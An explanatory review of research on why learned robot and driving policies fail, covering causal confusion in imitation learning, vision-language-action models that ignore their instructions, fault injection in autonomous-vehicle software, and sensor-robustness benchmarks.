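Many robots learn by imitation. A network receives recordings of what a person saw and did, and learns to predict the person's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a danger of this method with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, the network can predict braking well from the light, and may learn to brake only when the light is on. A network that has learned this doesn't brake for pedestrians when it drives, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed. If the image leaves out the dashboard, the network has to learn when to brake from the view of the road.

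The sensor is working correctly here, since the light really is on when the training data show it on. The learned rule treats an effect of braking as its cause. The light is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training without being the reason it is right.

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of networks learning several games and control tasks. With this extra input, the networks needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In the game Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not seen, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and collided about twice as often, although the collision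 counts varied widely.

Testing on more recordings from the same driver cannot expose such a shortcut, because the light and the braking always occur together in those recordings. Someone has to switch the light on or off independently of the braking and observe whether the expert brakes. In the notation of causal inference, the network should learn P(a | do(x)), the probability that the expert takes action a when someone sets the input to x, rather than P(a | x), the probability of a when x is only observed.

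The paper's remedy is to search for the right set of causes. An input with n features has 2ⁿ possible sets, or 1,024 for ten features. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any of these sets, then find the right one either by letting the network act and measuring its reward, or by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate sets lead to the most different actions. Both methods need data beyond the original recordings.

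### Why a robot can afford to ignore its instructions

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. An instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" acts as a rule for the task, so a robot that ignores it will do the wrong thing even if it sees well. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a short derivation to explain why training may do little to stop a robot from ignoring its instruction.

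Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(a | v) measures how uncertain the action remains, on average, once the image is known. Training penalises a network for giving a low probability to the demonstrated action, and the lowest average penalty, or loss, that it can reach equals this remaining uncertainty. The best possible losses with and without the instruction are therefore

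L_VLA = H(a | v, ℓ)

L_VA = H(a | v)

The difference between them is the information that the instruction adds about the action, written I(a; ℓ | v). This quantity is symmetric, so it also equals the information that the action adds about the instruction:

L_VA − L_VLA = I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

Since H(ℓ | v, a) cannot be negative, the difference is at most H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has seen only the image. In many robot datasets this is tiny, because a scene with a drawer in it nearly always comes with an instruction about the drawer. If it is at most some small number ε, then

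L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε

For example, suppose a dataset contains 100 demonstrations in the same kitchen. In 99 of them the instruction is "open the drawer", and in one it is "put the bowl on the stove". Then

H(ℓ | v) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

If people's movements vary enough that the lowest possible loss for a network using the instruction is 2 bits, a network that ignores the instruction can reach 2.08 bits or less, which is at most 4% worse. But if the robot later receives each instruction half the time, a network that always opens the drawer fails half its tasks. With 50 demonstrations of each task, H(ℓ | v) would be 1 bit, and ignoring the instruction could raise the loss by as much as 50%.

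The bound limits what a network gains by using the instruction, but it does not prove that the network will ignore the instruction. Xu and colleagues therefore also argue that a vision-only solution is simpler, so training that starts from random weights tends to find it first. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

### What happens when scene and instruction disagree

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a robot can perform tasks without instructions by training a model on images alone. RoboCasa and LIBERO are standard sets of simulated household tasks.

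| Test | Success with instructions | Success with images alone |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO Goal is the exception because it uses the same scene for several tasks. It has ten tasks, and 9.8% is roughly what a robot would score by always doing the same one. On the other tests, a high score is hardly evidence that a robot follows instructions.

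Lian and colleagues then trained on varied recordings of real robots. The vision-only model reached a loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with instructions, which they consider comparable. But it succeeded in almost none of its attempts in a simulator with visually different scenes, so a policy can fit its training data well and still be useless. A comparable model trained with instructions averaged 55.2% in the same simulator, so it had evidently learned something from them. The vision-only result therefore does not show that models trained with instructions ignore them.

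A more direct test is to give a trained robot a cue that conflicts with its instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Two widely used models, π0 and π0.5, attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% and 100% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never followed the camera angle but completed only 10% of the tasks. All the models had learned from the same data, which made it possible, but not inevitable, for a model to rely on the camera angle instead of the instruction.

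The same failure occurred in a physical robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, a purple cup and a blue towel in the background always went with "left", and a green cup without the towel went with "right". One variant of SmolVLA succeeded every time with these combinations, but went to the wrong side every time when they were swapped. The researchers then retrained it with a method that keeps changing how the network represents visual clues to the task, so that the instruction becomes the more dependable guide. The retrained robot succeeded in every swapped trial, though they trained only one model per condition. In simulation, the same method failed in one of three training runs of π0.5.

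*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark for such conflicts, and finds visual shortcuts in simulation and on real robots. Its remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, compares the movements a model produces with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference.

But giving the instruction more weight can backfire, because instructions can also override vision. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on tasks where they had swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five models almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

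To find out what drew the arm there, Zhang and colleagues restored the original scene and asked for a different object. Three models still moved the arm to the location of the scene's usual task, as a vision-only policy would. π0 and two related models moved it to where the requested object had been in training, so they had used the instruction, but only to recall a location. The researchers then blocked separate routes through π0.5's network. Blocking the route by which the instruction helps to find the object in the image stopped the arm from ever reaching the moved object. Blocking the direct route from instruction to movement increased the number of trials in which the arm reached the object from 29 to 64, by a stricter count. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and 199 of 200 reaches succeeded.

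Counterfactual Action Guidance increased the share of correct reaches on LIBERO-CF from 17.7% to 24.7%, but it reduced correct reaches for a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. This happened because amplifying the whole instruction also amplified the habit of reaching for the can's old location.

SmolVLA resisted the visual cue in the camera-angle experiment but followed the scene in this one, while π0.5 did the reverse. The models had learned from different data, two tasks in one case and a much larger set in the other, which probably affects which cue a model follows. Failure rates also depend on the set-up. Xu and colleagues report that π0 scored 0% on every part of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects or changes instructions. Zhang and colleagues measured average success rates of 7.5% with moved objects and 24.7% with changed instructions. Both teams' results are far below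 the roughly 94% that π0 achieves on the original tasks.

A shortcut can also come from the robot's own movements. In successful demonstrations, people always lift the arm after closing the gripper, so a network trained on them need not learn to check whether the gripper is holding anything. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, made a real robot close its gripper on nothing, and it lifted the arm anyway in 82% of trials. Doubling the number of demonstrations reduced this only to 80%. The researchers then added distractors to the camera images, wrote more detailed instructions and included relabelled pieces of failed attempts in the training data. After these changes, the robot lifted an empty gripper in 24% of trials and still lifted objects it had grasped in 92%.

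### One problem or two

One could regard sensor corruption and misgeneralisation as the same problem. A network receives only its input x, and both a noisy camera and a rearranged kitchen produce inputs that were rare or absent in training. Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, where they test their method on seven kinds of shift, including sensor noise, lighting, camera position, object layout and the wording of instructions. The method first trains without images the part of the network that produces movements, then lets visual information reach it only through a narrow channel. Across four models, this raised average success under the seven shifts by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

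The two problems can also combine. In Yang and colleagues' example, a knock to the camera mount shifts an obstacle's position in the robot's situation model. Gerigk and colleagues' experiment suggests that if a robot has learned to tell tasks apart by camera angle, such a knock could also make it carry out a different task.

However, accurate sensing corrects only errors that come from false input. The network in the brake-light example would have driven better with less information. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if a system that plans ahead has learned a biased estimate of which outcomes are desirable, a better model of the world may only help it pursue the wrong outcome more competently. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) likewise list behaviour that violates people's values separately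 from attacks that falsify a robot's camera images. However, they sort risks by source and did not test whether the same remedy works for both.

Liu and colleagues provide some experimental evidence for treating the two problems separately. They trained one version of their robot with noise, cropped images and missing inputs, a common way to prepare a network for imperfect sensors. It still lifted an empty gripper in 82% of trials, the same rate as the version trained without these changes. Varied training helps with either problem only if it includes the relevant variation. Training with noise helps a network handle noisy inputs, but it doesn't add examples in which lifting is wrong.

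Treating these as two problems is therefore more useful to someone who has to repair a robot, even though both fit the definition of a shift.

### Giving the system the truth

The thought experiment applied earlier to Schiaparelli can be used here as a practical test, by rerunning the scenario in which the system failed with the true state as input and everything else unchanged. If the error remains, the fault lies in what the system learned.

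Some of Shah and colleagues' experiments give the agent a complete and correct description of its small world, so better sensors could not have prevented its mistakes. In one experiment, agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved correctly.

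The test is harder to apply to a robot that turns images directly into movements. With a hand-written stop rule, researchers can insert the true state between perception and rule, but a single network has no such boundary. The nearest equivalent is to give the network a clean image of the real scene, which it may still misread. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 sometimes failed to find an object and sometimes found it but failed to act on its position. When they moved a can of soup, the network's internal signals for the word "soup" followed the can, even though the arm often went elsewhere. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, the signals barely distinguished the right object from the others, and correcting the routes through the network did not help. A clean image rules out the camera as the cause in both cases, but researchers can only tell the two failures apart by examining the network's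 internals.

It is also worth testing the robot when it has behaved correctly, because errors can cancel out, as they did for the person in the dark coat. Liu and colleagues do this with pairs of edited inputs. One edit, such as an irrelevant object beside the robot's path, should leave the action unchanged. The other, such as naming a different object, should change it in a known way. If R is the size of the unwanted change, as a fraction of the normal action, and S is the fraction of the required change that the robot makes, its score is

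GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A robot that ignores all its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success in trials designed to expose shortcuts, while the ordinary success rate had a correlation of 0.31 with success in those trials.

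## Experiments that feed a fixed rule with faulty perception

The test of rerunning a system on the true state is simplest when the system's rule is written by hand. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) applied this test to stop rules, using real video of pedestrians.

In their earlier study, a single camera tracked one participant, and the rule was to stop if the person came within 50 cm. The system missed no dangers, but its rate of unnecessary stops was 65%. The cause could have been the camera's poor depth measurement, the threshold, or the way the rule measured distance, but the data could not separate these possibilities.

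### Two ways to measure distance

The rule used only lateral distance, which is how far the person is to the left or right of the robot in the camera's view. It ignored depth. The obvious alternative is planar distance, the ordinary distance along the ground. Let Δ be the displacement from the robot to the person, R the robot's radius, and e an arrow of length 1 that points sideways across the camera's view. The two distances are

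d = ‖Δ‖ − R (planar)

d_lat = |Δ · e| − R (lateral)

Either rule stops the robot if its distance is below a threshold τ. If the positions are true, the lateral rule cannot miss a danger, and the proof takes two lines:

|Δ · e| ≤ ‖Δ‖, so d_lat ≤ d.

If d < τ, then d_lat < τ.

The first line holds because the sideways part of a displacement is never longer than the whole, so the lateral rule stops the robot whenever the planar rule does.

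It also stops the robot for someone 10 m behind it, provided that the person is in line with it. The people who trigger a stop occupy a strip of width 2(τ + R) that runs through the whole depth D of the scene, whereas the people who are really too close occupy a disc of radius τ + R. If people are spread evenly, the share of stops that are justified is the ratio of the two areas:

π(τ + R)² / (2(τ + R)D) = π(τ + R) / (2D)

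For a threshold of 0.5 m, a robot with a radius of 0.3 m and a scene 6 m deep, this is about 21%.

Taiwo and Ekechi checked the formula on three public recordings from fixed, elevated cameras, in which annotators had marked people's positions on the ground by hand. They placed a simulated stationary robot at each point of a 1 m grid and treated every combination of person, robot and moment as one sample. On these true positions, the lateral rule never failed to stop the robot when it should have, at any of four thresholds between 0.3 and 1 m, but only 5.6 to 31.9% of its stops were justified. In the scene called Zara01, 18.8% were justified at 0.5 m, close to the formula's prediction of 20.9%. A robot that responded to everybody in the scene spent 22 to 52% of its time stopped with nobody too close.

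A better camera would not remove these errors, because no camera was involved in them. The unnecessary stops in the earlier study are to be expected from its rule.

### The same rules on camera estimates

Taiwo and Ekechi then replaced the true positions with estimates from the video in two of the scenes, Zara01 and Hotel. A neural network detected people and points on their bodies. The best of three methods for locating people used the camera's known geometry to convert a body point, such as the ankles, into a position on the ground. Its typical error was 0.59 m in Zara01 and 0.51 m in Hotel. A cruder method estimated depth from the apparent nose-to-knee length, with typical errors of 1.72 m and 1.39 m. A tracker smoothed the positions and bridged up to two missed detections. If there was still no estimate, the robot proceeded.

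With the ground-plane method and a threshold of 0.5 m, the planar rule missed 56.7% of unsafe samples in Zara01 and 77.5% in Hotel. Most of these misses, 33.0 of the 56.7 percentage points in Zara01 and 64.2 of the 77.5 in Hotel, involved people for whom the system had no position. The remaining 23.7 and 13.3 points involved people whom the system had located incorrectly.

After a miss, later samples often failed to trigger a stop. In 806 of the 1,778 dangerous encounters in Zara01 (45%), the planar rule never stopped the robot.

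The table gives the results for Zara01 at the same threshold. The margin in two of the rows is an allowance for uncertainty.

| Source of positions | Rule | Unsafe samples missed | Safe samples with a stop | Stops that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Planar | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| True | Lateral | 0% | 8.5% | 19.0% |
| Ground-plane method | Planar | 56.7% | 0.5% | 64.5% |
| Ground-plane method | Lateral | 38.8% | 5.8% | 17.4% |
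| Ground-plane method | Planar with margin | 37.9% | 3.3% | 27.3% |
| Body-length method | Planar | 90.3% | 0.6% | 23.6% |
| Body-length method | Lateral | 54.3% | 4.3% | 17.5% |
| Body-length method | Planar with margin | 51.5% | 12.5% | 7.1% |

### Dividing the error between rule and perception

The complete system, with camera estimates and the lateral rule, missed 38.8% of unsafe samples in Zara01. An ideal system, with true positions and the planar rule, would have missed none. Taiwo and Ekechi used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to calculate how much of this difference was due to the rule and how much to perception. The method switches the factors from ideal to real one at a time, and averages each factor's effect over the possible orders of switching.

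There are two orders here. If the rule changes first, the miss rate stays at 0, and the change to camera estimates then raises it to 38.8%. If perception changes first, the miss rate rises to 56.7%, and the change to the lateral rule then reduces it by 17.9 points. The averages are

rule: ½ [(0 − 0) + (38.8 − 56.7)] ≈ −8.9 points

perception: ½ [(56.7 − 0) + (38.8 − 0)] ≈ 47.8 points

The rule's and perception's shares add up to the 38.8% (the paper's figures use unrounded rates). The rule's share is negative because the lateral rule prevents some misses by stopping the robot more often. The signs are reversed for false stops, where the rule contributed 6.9 points and perception −1.1. Perception's share is negative here because a person the camera never finds cannot trigger an unnecessary stop.

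Perfect perception would remove all 38.8 points of missed danger but leave the false stops, while switching to the planar rule would remove most of the false stops but add 17.9 points of missed danger. The two shares are useful for comparing causes, but they don't measure the improvement from a single repair, so the four original error rates are a better guide to what to change.

### What a margin can buy

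A robot can allow for error by stopping sooner. Taiwo and Ekechi subtracted two standard deviations of the estimated position error from the planar distance. With the ground-plane method, this rule missed no more danger than the lateral rule in any of the eight combinations of scene and threshold, and it produced fewer false stops in seven of them. It worked because the margin was small. The body-length method needed a much larger margin and produced 2.4 to 3.3 times as many false stops as the lateral rule.

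A margin cannot help with people who have no estimated position, because there is no distance to subtract it from. In Zara01, these people account for 33.0 of the 37.9 points of danger that the rule with a margin still missed, so a wider margin could remove at most the remaining 4.9 points.

The exact percentages apply to an unusual set-up. The robots were simulated and never moved, and the cameras looked down on the scene from above. The researchers had not tuned the detector for such views, and it found only 43% of people in Zara01 and 26% in Hotel. A detector trained on similar views would presumably miss fewer. But the researchers also used the true positions to match each detection to a person, which prevented the tracker from mistaking one person for another and removed some false detections. A real robot would have to cope with both problems. The proof about the lateral rule doesn't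 depend on this set-up.

### Faults that driving software absorbs

A complete driving system has many more places where an error can enter. Researchers study them with fault injection, which means deliberately introducing errors and observing the effects. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulators. They flipped bits in the graphics processor during 2,400 simulated drives with the NVIDIA software. Only 1.9% of these faults changed a command to the steering, throttle or brakes, and the car recovered every time. Another 7% or so crashed or froze the software, which a backup system can detect. In all, about 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no dangerous situations.

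Jha and colleagues give several reasons why a brief error may do little harm. The software recalculates its situation model many times a second, so a wrong value may be replaced before it has much effect. It also combines cameras with lidar and smooths both its estimates and its commands. At most moments, nothing is close enough for a brief error to matter.

Random testing is therefore a poor way to find the exceptions. Jha and colleagues looked for them with a quantity they call the safety potential,

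δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, another car moves into the lane and reduces δ from 20 m to 2 m. If the throttle command jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, even full braking comes too late.

The researchers used a probabilistic model of the Baidu software to predict δ for 41 types of fault in each of 7,200 camera frames. In under four hours, the model selected 561 critical faults, roughly one in 500 of the possible combinations. When the researchers injected these faults in the simulator, 460 of them brought the car within a metre of an obstacle or took it out of its lane. All 460 occurred in 68 frames, typically when a pedestrian first entered the situation model or when the car began to brake. Tracking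 can bridge a gap in detection only after the tracker has registered the pedestrian, which may be why faults were so dangerous when a pedestrian first entered the model.

A few variables also accounted for most of the critical faults: the throttle command (24%), an input to the command-smoothing controller (18%), and the obstacle category assigned after the software combined its sensor data (15%). The model never selected the obstacle category based on camera data alone as a fault location. Lidar data can still correct an error at that stage, but less independent information is available to correct one after the sensor data is combined.

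*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports a similar result on real hardware. It uses a language model to write fault tests for driving software. The software runs on the type of embedded computer used in cars and drives through a simulated world. In both the generated tests and the hand-written ones used for comparison, flipped bits did the least harm in perception, more in planning, and the most in control, where no later stage can correct them.

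The effect of dropped camera frames also depends on the manoeuvre. When the hand-written tests dropped 10% of frames, the car completed 94% of its runs following another vehicle and 89% of those around a sharp bend, but only 55% of those that required overtaking. At a drop rate of 1%, it completed at least 97% of runs of each type.

Simpler controllers tolerate less perception error. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, the rule was to brake hard if the estimated time to a collision fell below 1.2 seconds. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and nearly three quarters of those phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking by half a second on average. Across several kinds of traffic, detections that flickered on and off made the car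 alternately brake and accelerate in about half the runs. The controllers behaved as specified throughout, but they were designed on the assumption that detections would be stable.

Newer tools extend the search beyond the situation model to the sensors and the car's orders. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injects camera and lidar faults into Baidu's software, creates each new generation of test scenarios from the best of the last, and also examines the faults' effects in the physical world. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrupts the car's orders instead, for example so that it skips a checkpoint or crosses a restricted area. A car could carry out such an order without hitting anything, so a collision monitor might not intervene.

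### False perceptions at a junction

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the information a simulated car received as it approached a junction. Five cars with right of way crossed from the left, and the car's rule was to enter only during a predicted gap in the traffic. The researchers compared 8,695 baseline runs with 9,661 runs in which they injected errors. The baseline odds of a collision, meaning the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without, were about 0.01.

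| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| A crossing car goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.92 |
| The view is rotated | 2.52 |
| A phantom car appears | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| All distances are too long or too short by the same proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

These averages hide large differences. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no measurable effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. Rotating the view to the left, even by 25 degrees, made no significant difference, but rotating it 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2. Hiding or inventing the first crossing car multiplied the odds by six, while doing so with the third reduced them to a quarter of the baseline. The paper attributes these differences to this junction's layout and traffic, so the ranking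 in the table may not hold at another junction.

Errors that lasted for a whole run were worse than errors that came and went, with odds 3.86 times the baseline compared with 2.34 times. The researchers switched the lasting errors on with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50%, so on average only about 18% of the runs in that group contained one. The odds ratio between runs with a lasting error and runs without one must therefore be higher than 3.86.

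Another of the study's results looks doubtful by the same arithmetic. The car's smallest distance from another vehicle averaged 8.62 m in the baseline runs and 1.73 m less in the group with lasting errors. If errors in 18% of the runs had caused the whole reduction, the distance in those runs would have had to shrink by about 9.5 m on average, more than the baseline distance itself. Something besides the errors therefore seems to have differed between the baseline runs and the others. Comparisons among the runs with error injection are more reliable. In those runs, the odds of a collision rose from 0.64 times the baseline at a 1% probability of an error to 8.53 times at 50%.

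### A rescue rule that failed on good information

Some failures in experiments with a fixed rule have causes other than perception. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a rule resembling Asimov's first law. Every half second, a computer simulated about 30 of the robot's possible actions and predicted what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby. If every action left the person equally safe, the robot chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action least dangerous to the person, even at some risk to itself. A second robot played the person, and a marked area of the floor served as a hole.

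The rescuer reliably avoided the hole when alone. When the second robot headed for the hole, the rescuer intercepted it in every run and made it turn away. The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once, from the same distance. In some runs the rescuer tried to save both and saved neither. Over 33 runs, it saved at least one robot about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time.

The paper attributes this behavior to a tie rather than to bad sensing. The two rescues were equally good according to the rescuer's rule, and the rule had no way to choose between them. The rescuer also kept no memory of its previous choice, so it could switch between them every half second. An external motion-capture system tracked the robots, and the rescuer had both their positions. In the notation used earlier, R(s) was inadequate even though ŝ was close to s.

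Random variation helped. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the simulation sometimes predicted danger for one of them first, and the rescuer set off towards it. Frequent updating without memory also helped, because the simulation wrongly assumed that the other robots would move in perfectly straight lines, and each update corrected the resulting error. The driving software that Jha and colleagues tested tolerated brief faults in much the same way.

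A rule such as "keep to your first choice" would probably have prevented the indecision. Winfield and colleagues left the tie unbroken because they thought the choice of whom to save should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls the robot only "minimally ethical".

### From cause to frequency

These experiments are strong evidence about causes if only the perception changes between runs. Taiwo and Ekechi could attribute missed dangers to perception because they kept the people, robots and rule the same in both conditions. Something else apparently changed between the runs behind Nascimento and colleagues' distance results, so those results are weaker evidence about the effect of perception.

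They are much weaker evidence about how often a robot will cause harm in use. That rate depends on two quantities for each fault f:

rate of harm = Σ (rate of f in use) × P(harm | f)

Fault injection estimates only how often a fault leads to a hazard, and only for the situations that the researchers chose. Jha and colleagues obtained a hazard from 82% of the faults they selected and from none of those they injected at random, but neither figure is an accident rate. Researchers can also have to judge how severe an injected fault should be. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues offers four levels from mild to extreme and can apply a fault to consecutive frames, but some of its settings are heuristic.

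Suppose that one in 500 corrupted values leads to a hazard. A car whose computer corrupts a value once every 10,000 hours of driving would then average one hazard every 5 million hours, while a car whose computer does so every 10 hours would average one every 5,000 hours. The injection experiment would give the same result for both cars, and only records from cars in use could show how often each computer corrupts a value.

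## Experiments that damage the sensors of learned robot policies

Researchers can test a learned policy, the network that controls a robot's movements, by keeping the task and the network the same, damaging one sensor at a time, and counting how often the robot fails. The network has no separate stop rule that they could hold fixed on its own.

Much of this work uses LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which some models scored well without using their instructions. The policy controls a simulated arm and receives an instruction such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", pictures from a fixed camera and usually pictures from a second camera on the arm's wrist. Many policies also receive the position of the arm's hand, a form of proprioception, which is a robot's sensing of its own body. The tasks come in four groups of ten. LIBERO Spatial varies the arrangement of the objects, Object varies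 the objects themselves, Goal varies what the robot must do with them, and Long contains longer tasks. A program checks whether the robot has completed each task.

A robustness benchmark repeats these tasks with a fault of known size, such as a tilted camera, and compares the success rates with and without the fault. The simulator can recreate each starting position exactly, so the fault should be the only difference between the runs.

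### Changing the robot and keeping the task

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's hardware and set-up. They tested nine models with eleven kinds of change, each at five levels of severity, in 881,500 attempts. For the eight models tested on all four groups of tasks, average success fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the harshest. The table shows some of the changes at the middle level.

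| Change | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 93.2% |
| Fixed camera moved 20 degrees around the workspace and closer or farther away | 44.8% |
| Fixed camera twisted by 10 degrees | 59.6% |
| Robot's base shifted by 5 cm and turned by 10 degrees | 69.2% |
| All movements rotated by 10 degrees | 75.2% |
| Wrist camera twisted by 4 degrees and shifted by 1 cm | 89.0% |
| All movements 20% too large or too small | 90.8% |
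| Noise of 1 cm and 2 degrees in the reported hand position | 93.1% |

Cui and colleagues checked that the robot could still do the tasks. To test the rotated movements, they replayed human demonstrations with the rotation reversed, and these succeeded about as often as ordinary replays. In the camera tests, a needed object was out of view in only 5% of attempts. In one condition where the moved camera hid nothing, OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, succeeded in 23% of attempts. The picture was accurate but unfamiliar, so this is a case of distribution shift.

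Training on altered pictures helped only with the alterations that the training included. Averaged over the five levels, OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had received such training, succeeded in 78.7% of attempts with a moved camera (against 59.0% for the original) and 86.7% with a twisted camera (against 70.1%). Its training had not included altered pictures from the wrist camera, and it did no better than the original when that camera was altered (72.3% against 73.0%). It also did no better when all movements were rotated (66.3% against 67.3%). Rotating the movements leaves the first picture identical, so training on altered pictures would not teach a model to recognise the rotation.

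Outdated information reduced success even more than moving the camera did. When the researchers ran the control loop at 5 steps per second instead of 20, average success fell to 15.3%. Each command then moved the arm much farther, and OpenVLA-OFT, which carries out eight commands before it processes a new picture, went 1.6 seconds between pictures instead of 0.4. Its success fell to a tenth of its usual rate. Allowing four times as many steps raised success only to a fifth of the usual rate, but processing a new picture every 0.4 seconds raised it to four fifths.

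### Relative and absolute commands

Most of the models give relative commands, such as "move 1 cm to the left". X-VLA instead gives absolute commands, which specify the position the hand should reach. When all movements were rotated by 2 to 25 degrees, X-VLA succeeded in 96.8% of attempts, almost as many as without the fault. The other models averaged between 46% and 78%.

Geometry suggests a reason. Suppose the hand is 10 cm from its goal and a calibration error rotates every horizontal movement by θ = 25 degrees. If e is the distance to the goal before a movement aimed straight at it, the distance afterwards is

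e′ = 2 sin(θ/2) × e ≈ 0.43e

The first movement therefore ends 4.3 cm from the goal. An absolute command still specifies the same goal, so the controller repeatedly measures the remaining gap and moves the hand closer, to 1.9 cm, then 0.8 cm, then 0.4 cm. A relative policy might plan the same 10 cm as eight steps of 1.25 cm. Each step adds 0.54 cm of error in the same direction, so the hand also ends up 4.3 cm away, and the policy can correct this only when it processes another picture.

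Cui and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and in how many commands it plans at once. The time between pictures cannot be the only factor for the relative policies, because Cosmos Policy carries out 16 commands between pictures, twice as many as OpenVLA-OFT, but did better with rotated movements (78.1% against 67.3%).

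Absolute commands also have a weakness, because the controller can close the gap only if it has an accurate hand position. If the position sensor has a constant bias of 2 cm, the controller will stop the hand 2 cm from the goal and measure no remaining gap. Noise in the reported hand position also reduced X-VLA's success rate the most. At the harshest level, 5 cm and 8 degrees, the rate fell by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.1 for π0.5. NORA and MolmoAct lost nothing, but only because their software never gives them the hand position.

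### Noise in the report and noise in the controller

In these tests, the noise affected only the copy of the hand position sent to the policy. The motor controller still used the true joint angles, so the arm carried out each command correctly. OpenVLA-OFT evidently located the arm from the images. When Cui and colleagues gave it random or frozen hand positions, it succeeded in 97.0% of LIBERO Spatial attempts, the same rate as without a fault.

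They then added the noise to the controller's own estimate of the arm's state. At 5 mm this made no noticeable difference. Success fell to 89.0% at 1 cm and to 47.0% at 2 cm, compared with 96.0% when 2 cm of noise was added only to the policy's copy. In a real arm, a biased joint sensor would corrupt both, so the main benchmark understates the damage it would do.

A second benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict the first. It tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance at three levels. The models kept on average 39% of their normal success with noise in the hand position, and 33% when part of the picture was covered, the only disturbance that was worse.

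Both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT, apparently in the same trained version, so differences between the models or their types of command cannot explain their different results. Chen and colleagues found that the model's success rate fell from 92.5% to 52% with noise of 1 cm and 5 degrees, to 24% at 3 cm, and to 11.5% at 5 cm. The amount of noise cannot explain the difference either, because the mildest noise in Chen and colleagues' study was smaller, in both distance and angle, than the harshest in LIBERO-RIG, which left the model at 94.7%.

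Part of the loss may come from the test set-up. Compressing the pictures very lightly, at a JPEG quality of 90 out of 100, reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 92.5% to 70%. In *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model lost only about 4 points at the harshest of five compression levels. Chen and colleagues' results for irrelevant objects on the table are also odd. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of undisturbed attempts and 75.5% with one extra object, but in 93% with five. If the extra objects caused the loss, five should have done more harm than one, so something else in the disturbed runs seems to have lowered success by about 20 points. That would not explain why success falls steeply, from 52% to 11.5%, as the noise in the hand position increases.

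The point where the noise enters most likely explains the rest. Chen and colleagues also tested the models with all proprioception replaced by zeros.

| Model | No fault | 5 cm noise in hand position | All proprioception missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 31.0% | 70.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 16.5% | 64.5% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 11.0% | 55.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 32.5% | 0.5% |
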